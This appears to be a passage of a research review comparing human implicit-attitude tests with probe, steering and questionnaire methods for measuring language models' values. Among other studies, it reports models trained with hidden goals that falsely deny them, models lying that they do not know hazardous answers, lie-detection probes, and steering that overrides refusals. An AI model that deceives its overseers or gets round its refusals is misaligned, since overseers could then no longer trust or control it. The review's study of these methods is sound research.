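In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, curiosity and patriotism, on six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in a short passage. GPT-4o rated every word of the passage from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and the probe learned to predict these ratings.

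The instructions required every relevant sentence to name the value, so a probe might have learned to detect little more than the name. But the probes also worked on stories that showed a value without naming it, such as one about children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on the matching probe than on the others, and so did passages in which a model reasoned about a decision with a particular value in mind.

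The probes' transfer from definitions to stories is good evidence of decoding. It doesn't show what the models favour, because a story about curiosity would score high on the curiosity probe whether or not the model leaned towards curiosity.

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, came closer to measuring a model's own leaning. They trained probes on three existing datasets of texts labelled with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. The probes had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then used them to follow ten-turn conversations between three models and a simulated user. Without instructions, the models leaned towards self-direction over security and, less clearly, towards universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power. Liscio and colleagues got these scores by feeding the text of each conversation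 back into the model. The scores therefore describe the values expressed in the conversation, which a human reader could also have rated, and don't establish whether the same leaning would appear in a decision.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a link to behaviour. They trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using ETHICS, a set of scenarios about five approaches to morality: deontology (following rules), utilitarianism (judging by consequences), virtue, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes' accuracy on new scenarios of the same kind ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue. Accuracy fell sharply on other kinds of scenario. A deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue scenarios correctly, and a common-sense probe classified only 51% of the justice scenarios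 correctly, which is about chance. The probes' confidence scores remained high even when their classifications were wrong.

Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model becomes less consistent when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. They scored the conflict as:

conflict = |p₁ − p₂| × the smaller of the two confidences

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probes' probabilities, and each probe's confidence is twice the distance between its probability and 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The researchers had each model answer every scenario ten times and measured how much its answers varied. The correlation between conflict and variation was .36 for Mistral 7B, .29 for Qwen 2.5 7B and .32 for Llama 3.3 70B.

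These correlations are several times the average for the IAT in the largest meta-analysis, but the difficulty of the scenarios may explain them. A difficult or confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers vary, even if the model never used the information that the probes decode. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not control for it. They also found that rewording a scenario without changing its meaning often changed the probes' predictions, so the probes had partly learned how ETHICS phrases each kind of scenario. This reliance on phrasing also weakens their argument that poor transfer between frameworks reveals separate ethical representations, since each framework in ETHICS has its own template.

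### Lies have a clearer criterion

Nobody can look up a model's true values to see whether a probe has read them correctly. A probe for lies is easier to check, because researchers can ask a model a question when it has no reason to lie, then see whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. If probes for lies work poorly, we should be cautious about probes for values, whose mistakes are harder to notice.

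Probes for lies work extremely well on the kind of lie they were trained on, but can do much worse on other kinds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five probes trained on examples in which the model was told to be honest or deceptive but the answer was the same either way. On new examples of this kind, three of the five had a perfect AUC of 1.000. On two other datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722. Four scored above 0.95 on the one that also signalled deception in the instructions, but none scored above 0.706 on the role-plays, where the answer itself was deceptive. The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than a lie. Model size might also matter, since a probe that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.964 on the role-plays.

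Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied a harder case from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In this case, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. On these lies, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer distinguished the lies from honest answers well, so the choice of layer alone could reverse the result.

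High scores on this dataset are also suspect. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.916, without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and directions built from deceptive and honest role-play separated them no better than random directions did at the middle layer.

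The team had more success with a direction for knowledge. They recorded activations for 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

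Different lies also seem to need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using one probe for all lies raised the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline. Using the best probe for each type of lie raised it by 0.108, but picking those probes required knowing the results in advance.

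A probe should also provide information that self-report doesn't. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models trained to have hidden goals, which they falsely denied having. The probes detected the denials with a median AUC of 90.8%, but a much simpler score, based on the models' token probabilities when they reported on themselves, did just as well, at 91.3%.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Steering pushes the activations along that direction, and ablation removes whatever part of them lies along it:

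steering: h′ = h + αu

ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u

Here h is the list of activations, u is a direction of length 1, h·u is how far h extends along u, and α is the steering strength. If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

Ablation experiments show that models use some of the information that probes decode. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a direction that a probe had found to separate true from false statements, and the model's behaviour flipped on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% after removing random features. The features most aligned with the probe had about half the effect of an equally small set that combined alignment with a strong influence on the output (6.8% against 12.1%), so the features that best match a probe need not be the ones that most affect behaviour.

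The best evidence that models use moral information comes from Liga and colleagues, who searched 14 models for attention heads that affected their moral answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When the researchers removed the ten heads they had identified in each model, the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in the ETHICS dataset shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they removed ten random heads.

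But these heads mattered just as much when the models judged whether an action was imprudent, a remark rude or a conclusion poorly supported. The models did represent which kind of standard was involved, but removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. We also still can't tell from a model's judgement that theft is wrong whether it would avoid helping a thief.

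Steering has had larger effects on decisions. Zhang and colleagues steered models along their value directions while the models read a story with two possible actions, and the models became more likely to choose the action that fitted the value. Steering also changed whether the models judged a story relevant to the value, but not whether they judged an abstract description relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be "stable anchors" in the model. A more mundane explanation is that the models were already almost certain about the descriptions, which left little room for change, whereas the stories left more room because the researchers had removed the most one-sided ones.

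Steering can also wear off or affect something other than its intended target. Liscio and colleagues found that effects that looked successful early in a conversation often faded or reversed within ten turns, especially when the simulated user argued for the opposite value. Xu and colleagues' steering along their ethical-framework directions changed whether the models preferred the option labelled A or B, but not how often they chose the ethically correct one.

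Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested for such mistakes. They built one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, then had a language model score how strongly each answer applied each framework. When they told the models which framework to use, that framework's score rose and the other's fell. But the steering vectors moved both scores in the same direction, and replacing one vector with the other changed a score by at most a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1.

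The arithmetic explains why. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a difference d:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

In Xu and Sun's data, d made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The proportion is about the same for the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), where s = (4, 0) and d = (0, 1), and these point in nearly the same direction. The shared part, s, was close to the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. A comparison with random vectors would not have revealed that the shared part dominated, because random vectors don't make a model reason about ethics at all. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it does not always fail.

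A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that directions from which researchers could decode empathy changed behaviour only partly, if at all.

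### An earlier attempt with word embeddings

Engineers tried something very similar to ablation on word embeddings. According to Reblitz-Richardson, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that gender bias in embeddings lies along particular directions, and that removing those directions from the vectors can reduce it. After this change, "nurse" might be no closer to "she" than to "he".

But WEAT experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and by Katô and Miyao showed that the bias could survive in applications. The rest of the vector may still place "nurse" near "receptionist" and other jobs held mostly by women, and an application can also learn stereotypes from its own training data. Forscher and colleagues' meta-analysis similarly found that people's implicit scores shifted without a matching change in behaviour.

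A failed ablation is also hard to interpret because the information may survive elsewhere in the model. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that removing a direction for morality had no reliable effect on moral ratings. The researchers then subtracted it twice, which turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4) in the earlier example, and the ratings changed. The model might have represented morality in several places, so removing one made little difference. But reversing a direction is a different intervention from removing it, because it gives the model activations that contradict the text.

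### A probe trained on the model's own choices

Most value probes learn from labels that describe a text, so they can show that a model recognises a value but not that it favours it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) instead used models' own choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose between two tasks, such as mathematics problems and requests for fiction, and used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activations after the model had read the task.

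On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utility was .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, it was .83 and .87. The probe might have learned only what kinds of task each model tends to choose, so Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a program that represents the content of a text but makes no choices. The second probe predicted the utilities less well.

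The researchers also kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences. Normally, Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than the harmless ones. The text encoder's probe still scored the harmless tasks higher, though by a smaller margin than before. This is evidence that the direction tracks the model's current preferences and not only the content of the task.

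The researchers steered Gemma by adding the preference direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% when they steered against that task to 99% when they steered equally strongly towards it. A random direction had no effect. Steering with the preference direction could also override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests.

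Gilg and colleagues therefore have evidence for decoding, use and favouring in the same model, which none of the other studies of values has. But the favouring may not last. A single prompt changed which tasks the probe rated highly, so a reading from the ordinary assistant may be a poor guide to the same model playing another character. The probe is also limited by the choices it was trained on, and Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities fitted to such choices did not predict how well models worked for an outcome.

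### What a strong push leaves unproved

A surgeon who applies a current to the motor cortex can make a patient's hand close. The movement shows that this part of the brain can control the hand, but not that the patient was about to make a fist. Similarly, strong enough steering can put a model in a state that ordinary text would never produce, and its behaviour in that state may not reflect any tendency it had before. Liscio and colleagues used the weakest steering that had a clear effect because stronger steering damaged the writing, and Zhang and colleagues found that steering failed altogether when it was too strong.

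Didenko and colleagues' experiments show how easily someone could mistake such an effect for a value. They added value directions to the activations of four models and reversed between 50% and 100% of the models' choices. In three of the models, the intervention worked about equally well at every depth, including the first layer, before the model had processed the scenario much. The emancipative or secular option was also listed second in more than 90% of the scenarios where they could identify it, so a direction that merely pushed the model towards answering "B" would have reversed many of the same choices. The researchers did not test the directions on their control scenarios, and they concede that the results do not prove that these signals control what the models do without intervention.

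Ablation avoids pushing a model towards a value, but its results can still mislead. Removing a direction may disrupt a decision even if ordinary variation along that direction is unrelated to which option the model chooses. Similarly, draining the petrol will stop any car, but the amount of petrol in the tank doesn't explain why some drivers speed. A direction explains the model's choices only if unaltered activations along it predict those choices, and changing the activations within the range that ordinary text produces alters them.

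Predicting a model's choices better does not guarantee more control over them. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted choices better on Qwen than on Gemma, but when they steered both models with the same methods, Qwen's choices did not shift the way Gemma's did. Qwen's preferences may be spread over many parts of the network, so that changing one layer has little effect, or the probe may have detected information that correlates with Qwen's choices but does not cause them.

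## Do the scores stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?

A person's score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) can change a lot from one sitting to the next, although different parts of a single test usually agree well. To check that agreement, researchers typically calculate one D score from the shorter blocks and another from the longer blocks, then correlate the two and adjust for each being only part of the test. A meta-analysis in *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) found that internal consistency averaged .80 across 257 studies, while the correlation between people's scores from two sittings averaged .50 across 58 studies.

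A temporary influence may affect a participant's IAT score throughout one session but not the next. For example, a news report about a crime could make a participant faster at one pairing in every block of today's test but not in next month's. On Greenwald and colleagues' reading of the figures, 80% of the variation in scores is systematic within a session, made up of 50% that lasts from one occasion to another and 30% that does not. The other 20% is random noise.

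Greenwald and Lai point out that the lasting half can include stable differences between people that are unrelated to the attitude the test should measure, such as, perhaps, how easily someone switches between sorting rules. Gradual changes in attitude don't seem to explain the drop from .80 to .50, because retests at the longest intervals in the data gave correlations similar to those for retests within two days.

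Questionnaire scores are more stable over time than scores on implicit measures. *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies that tested people repeatedly. The average correlation over time was .54 for implicit measures and .75 for matching self-reports, although the two kinds of measure had similar internal consistency. Some indirect tests are much less stable than the IAT. In Greenwald and Lai's meta-analysis, the approach–avoidance task had a retest correlation of only .10, though this came from just four results. Low stability over time is hard to reconcile with early researchers' assumption, noted by Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024), that implicit measures captured durable associations stored in memory.

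With a retest correlation of .50, someone who scores one standard deviation above average today should score only half a standard deviation above it next time. Greenwald and colleagues therefore say that a single IAT cannot diagnose an individual. They compare it to blood pressure, which researchers routinely measure several times. The average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of .89, which is exactly what the standard formula for averaging predicts:

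(8 × 0.50) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89

The same limit applies even where the IAT has predicted something important. In a 2010 study by Nock and colleagues, an IAT measuring how strongly people associate themselves with death or suicide predicted the odds of a suicide attempt within six months. Greenwald and Lai still think it is unjustified to use a single test of this kind to judge whether a particular patient is about to attempt suicide.

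Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead Long Live the IAT*, accepts that retest reliability is modest but argues that critics exaggerate the problem by comparing the IAT with intelligence tests or tests for depression. This is a fair defence of using the IAT in research on groups, but a weaker defence of the Project Implicit website, which labelled each visitor's preference after a single test.

### How much can measurement error explain?

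Random error in either measure makes a correlation look smaller than it is. The formula for this attenuation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the true correlation between an implicit attitude and discrimination is .30, the test has a reliability of .50, and the measure of discrimination has one of .60. Then the observed correlation should be about:

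0.30 × √(0.50 × 0.60) = 0.30 × 0.548 = 0.16

Researchers can also use the same reliabilities to estimate a true correlation from an observed one. The average correlation of .10 in the largest meta-analysis would become 0.10 ÷ 0.548 = .18. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only .55, so defenders of the IAT can reasonably say that weak correlations partly reflect unreliable measurement.

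The correction estimates how strongly two things would be related if both were measured without error. An employer predicting what one manager will do has only that manager's noisy score, so the uncorrected figure is the right one for that purpose. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. In Bai and colleagues' experiment they may be related, because GPT-4's word list and its decision shared a prompt. That may already have inflated the correlation, and correcting it upwards could inflate it further.

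The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. If people take the IAT and then make a decision in the same session, influences that last through the session can affect both, so the test's internal consistency of .80 may be the better figure. With that figure, the expected correlation in the example is .21 instead of .16, and measurement error explains less of the shortfall.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the IAT's low stability is a fault. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argue that we should expect both low stability and weak prediction, because implicit measures capture passing states rather than fixed traits. Machery was not persuaded. Dai and Albarracin, in *It's Time to Do More Research on the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, agree that scores should vary if the test responds to context. But they point out that most studies measured the behaviour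 in the same session as the implicit attitude. A passing state should last those few minutes, so changes in state cannot explain the weak correlations between implicit attitudes and behaviour.

Using several tests and modelling what they have in common is a better remedy than the formula. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit attitude measures*, tested attitudes towards Black and White people four times, two weeks apart, with three implicit measures and a questionnaire. When they corrected for inconsistency between items, the measures were more stable, and the three implicit measures correlated substantially with one another. *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019), a reanalysis on Schimmack's blog, finds that the attitudes were stable over the period and unaffected by context. If so, the instability of a single score is mostly error. But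 Schimmack also concludes that all the measures had low validity, so removing the error did not make them good tests of prejudice.

### Do the scores describe people or places?

Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed a different explanation in 2017, the "bias of crowds". They argued that a score shows how easily certain ideas come to mind when the person takes the test, which depends on the person's surroundings as well as the person. They wanted to explain why individual scores are unstable while group averages are steady, why young children show as much bias as adults, and why scores predict behaviour weakly for individuals but strongly for regions.

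According to Greenwald and Lai, the main evidence Payne and his co-authors offered was that White respondents' average IAT scores in each US state were very stable over ten years. Payne and his co-authors also reanalysed an experiment on 18 college campuses that had tested ways to reduce implicit bias. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) reports that students' individual scores correlated only .25 between the first test and the follow-up, but the campus averages correlated .72. The paper imagines students who walk past a Confederate monument every day on their way to class. If the monument brings anti-Black associations to mind, it will raise the campus average each time students are tested, whoever takes the test.

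Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that an ordinary individual attitude, measured with a lot of error, would produce the same pattern. Suppose random error in a student's D score has a standard deviation of 0.40, while true campus averages differ by about 0.05. Nobody could see a difference that small in one student's score, but the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With 400 students per campus, it falls to 0.40 ÷ 20 = 0.02. The campuses will then keep roughly the same order from one test to the next, even if the order of the students changes.

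Connor and Evers sorted scores from the Project Implicit website by day of the week to show how little such stability proves. Average bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and these daily averages had a retest correlation of .95. Yet the weekday explained only about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's own earlier score. They thought it absurd to conclude from the stable averages that implicit bias is mainly a property of weekdays.

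Payne and colleagues answered that this criticism restates their model, since they had always said that averaging removes error. They also showed that averaging alone does not create stability. When they shuffled students randomly among the campuses, the correlation of .72 fell to about the level for individuals, so the campuses must really differ. They had meant that the variation between situations is more reliable than the variation between people, not that it is larger.

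The two sides therefore agree about the statistics, but the campus averages cannot settle their remaining disagreement. A campus may have a high average because its surroundings affect everyone there, or because more biased students enrol. Evidence about the history of slavery has the same problem. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* reports that White residents of places that depended more on slave labour before abolition show more pro-White bias today, even after researchers control for self-reported attitudes. Segregation and unequal wealth could keep producing these associations in whoever lives there, but families could also have passed them down. Following people who move would be a better test, because newcomers' scores should drift towards the local average if the surroundings matter most.

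Group averages can change too. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* analysed 4.4 million tests that Americans took online over 13 years. Average implicit bias about race, skin tone and sexual orientation moved towards neutral, while bias about age and disability stayed much the same. Averaging also removes only random error. If everyone is faster at one pairing because the names in it are more familiar, averaging more tests won't correct for that.

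### What counts as a retest for a language model?

A language model has no mood, has no memory of the first test in a fresh session, and stays the same from month to month unless the company updates it. Repeating a prompt therefore mostly checks how much randomness the software adds when it samples tokens. A researcher can remove nearly all of that randomness by having the software always take the most probable token, but perfect agreement between the answers is then little evidence about the model's values. This setting can also distort the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that it gives wrong estimates of both how closely a model's answers match people's on average and how the answers are distributed.

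Recent models often answer consistently when the same prompt is repeated. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered two questions as each of 340 survey respondents, ten times per respondent. The reliability of a single run on the two questions was .60 and .77 with GPT-5.4-mini, but about .97 or higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, well above the IAT's .50. These figures measure how consistently the models answered, not whether their answers matched those of the real respondents.

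A harder retest changes something that should not matter, though people may disagree about what that includes.

| What the researcher changes | What a different score could mean |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Sampling noise |
| The wording of a question | Noise, or a real difference in meaning between the wordings |
| The order of the answers | The model favours a position in the list |
| The instructions, role or language | The score belongs to a persona or a setting and not to the model in general |
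| The model version | The two versions may really have different values |

A measure can pass one of these retests and fail another. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) scored how far models gave way to a user's opinion on different questions. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the pattern of scores across questions was nearly the same under two wordings of the opinion (a correlation of .92) but unrelated under two orders of the answers (−.01). Most of the pattern came from how the model answered without pressure from the user, and this part did not reappear when the order of the answers changed.

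As with the campuses, averages can stay steady while individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but models switched between right and wrong answers on individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. In *Value Entanglement*, models rated items in batches of ten for morality or economic value, on a scale from −10 to 10. Ratings of the same item varied by about 2.4 points depending on the other items in its batch, but the averages over many batches had a median reliability of 1.00 for morality and .96 for economic value.

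When an IAT score fails to predict behaviour, random error may be the reason, because nobody can give a person the test 1,000 times and average the results. A researcher can do this with a prompt to a language model, which makes the random error negligible. If the average still fails to predict the model's behaviour, the failure must have another cause.

It is less clear what the average describes. An IAT score describes the person who took the test, but a language model's score could describe the model, the character it is playing, or only the prompt. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, one instruction to play an evil character reversed which tasks a probe rated highly. Some researchers give a model many personas and treat them as a sample of people, but the test's reliability can then depend on which personas they chose.

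Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, treated each model as one respondent. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in English and Chinese. The profiles were consistent enough from run to run that the team could identify a model from its answers, but switching language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others. It also changed how often the models gave a usable answer. Kimi-K2 left 34% of items unanswered in English and 6% in Chinese. A score based only on answered items may look stable even when the share of unanswered items has changed.

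Models from the same company can also score very differently, so a result for one may not hold for the others. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one dimension that accounted for 47% of the differences in their scores. It seemed partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. Scores on this dimension ranged from −10.34, for GPT-5.4-Pro, to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13 points apart. A researcher who tests one version and reports the values of "Gemini" may be describing a version that most users never use.

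### Three questionnaires and 17 models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked both reliability and validity in the same models. They used direct questionnaires, not implicit tests, but the problems they found can affect any score that depends on a prompt. They gave 17 models a 22-item questionnaire about sexism, an 8-item one about racism and a 30-item one about morality. The models whose size is public have between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters. The team put each item in its own prompt and repeated everything with five random seeds.

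They then reworded the items, reversed the order of the answers, or changed the end of the prompt from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Averaged over the 17 models, the share of answers that stayed the same was:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Reversed answers | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Colon to question mark | 92% | 89% | 88% |

Jung and colleagues call the models' reliability acceptable when items are reworded and low when the order of the answers is reversed. The two changes altered about as many answers, but the researchers judged them by different standards. For rewording, they compared the models with 144 Americans who answered both the original and reworded items. These people also changed many of their answers, and most models stayed within the human range. For reversed order, the researchers expected almost no change,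 because earlier research had found that order has little or no effect on people. The models therefore react to rewording much as people do, but they are more sensitive than people to the order of the answers.

Some results were much more extreme than the averages. When the answer options were reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers about sexism. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept none of its answers about racism, though it had kept all of them when only the punctuation changed. A model that always chose the first option would show the same pattern, and its score would be perfectly repeatable but have nothing to do with racism. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70% of its answers about racism after the reversal but only 64% after the punctuation change, so most of its inconsistency may be ordinary randomness.

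*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, found much less sensitivity to order. With fixed answer options, models' average scores in the normal and reversed orders correlated at .93, and reversal raised scores by only 0.03 on average. The two studies are compatible because *AuAu* compared models' average scores, while Jung and colleagues counted changes in single answers. Order is therefore less of a concern for ranking models than for interpreting one answer.

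The questionnaires passed the first validity check, because their scores correlated in three ways that psychologists expect from research on people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37).

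Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with what the models did. For sexism, the models wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and the researchers counted stereotypically male and female words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and White people who were planning to move, and the researchers compared how prosperous those neighbourhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. One model did not follow the instructions well enough, which left 16 models.

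No questionnaire predicted the matching behaviour. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, and at most weakly positive for the others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters. Random error cannot explain the negative correlations, because it pulls a correlation towards zero but does not reverse it. So a score can stay the same when the punctuation changes, and even correlate with other questionnaires as theory predicts, but still be a poor guide to how the model will treat people.

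The negative correlations are less certain. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about .50 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The measures of behaviour also have faults. The list of "communal" words that the researchers treated as stereotypically female includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man would use "him" or "his", so two letters that differed only in their pronouns could count as evidence of sexism. The housing task may partly test knowledge of which areas are prosperous. Gemma 3 1B recommended equally prosperous areas to Black and White users, but a model that small may lack the knowledge it would need to steer them by race. Larger models tended to look worse on this task and better on the questionnaire, which would produce a negative correlation even if size had nothing to do with racism.

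Jung and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire reliably measures how the model responds to questionnaires, but not how it responds to requests like the one for a letter.

### What happens when a model may decline to choose?

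Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models have stable cultural values. They asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The average shift in a model's answers was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of format could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

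The team also tested models indirectly by having them judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. For some values, especially long-term versus short-term orientation, the results shifted considerably when the team asked a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating, or told it that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues regard these roles as interchangeable for judging a letter, which is debatable, since a coach and an employer want different things from one. But a lasting preference for collectivism should probably persist when the role changes.

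Khan and colleagues got their most striking result when they revisited the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from forced choices. They had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a middle option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice. That is plausible, because someone who has to pick between two identical cups will pick one, perhaps always the one on the left. But GPT-4o may also have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer about human lives, and forcing a choice is one way to get past that answer. Either any leaning is too weak to appear when the model can avoid choosing, or the model conceals it, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

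Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how much this matters for comparisons between what models say and what they choose. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. These are the stated preferences. The revealed preferences came from 3,000 dilemmas in which each option favoured different values. The researchers then calculated how well the two rankings matched, with and without the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends":

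- When models had to choose in both tasks, the match varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B the correlation was about .2.
- When models could decline to choose between the abstract values but not in the dilemmas, the match improved across models. Llama's correlation rose to about .7.
- When models could decline in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

If forced answers about abstract values are often close to random, dropping them leaves only the clearer preferences, which would explain the improvement. Dropping them can also leave very little to rank. There are 120 possible pairs of 16 values, and every model declined to choose in at least 48% of its stated comparisons. In the last condition, some models answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to nearly every dilemma, leaving too few choices to support a ranking, so the collapse there does not show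 that models act against their values.

A researcher could thus report that the same model acts on its stated values or that it ignores them, depending on which answers the prompt allowed. More capable models' actions matched their stated preferences more closely when only the stated preferences allowed neutrality (.58 across 16 models), but the match had no clear relationship with capability under the other two procedures.

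Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and with the Claude models it consistently moved them further away. Whether a test should allow "Depends" as an answer varies with the test's purpose. A chatbot that advises a user can say that the answer depends on the details, so a test that forbids this will exaggerate its leanings. An AI agent has to either send an email or not send it, so a test on which it mostly answers "Depends" is a poor predictor of what it will do.

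## Do the scores show the subject's own attitude or associations it has learned?

A score can stay the same for years without describing the subject's own attitude. Suppose someone with a severe peanut allergy takes an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about peanuts. They know that other people enjoy peanuts, which may make it easy to pair "peanuts" with "pleasant". *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test* (Olson and Fazio, 2004) uses this example to argue that the test mixes attitudes with "extrapersonal associations", which people have in memory but don't use in their own evaluation. The problem is more severe for language models because they learn mostly from text that people wrote.

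### Apples, candy bars and a personalised test

Some of the first evidence came from *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test* (Karpinski and Hilton, 2001), which compared an IAT about apples and candy bars with direct questions. Participants favoured apples more strongly on the IAT than in their answers, and the two measures did not correlate. When participants were offered an apple or a candy bar at the end, their answers predicted which they chose, but their IAT scores did not. People have little reason to lie about whether they like candy bars, and most know from experience. Karpinski and Hilton concluded that the IAT had measured associations from the participants' environment, in which apples have a better reputation than candy bars.

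Olson and Fazio explain that such information could affect the score because participants have to link a category label to "pleasant" or "unpleasant" as fast as they can, and any fact that makes the link easier will speed them up. Jan De Houwer had already shown how much the labels matter in an experiment where British participants sorted people as British or foreign. They paired "British" with pleasant words more easily, even though the British examples included a mass murderer and the foreign examples included Einstein.

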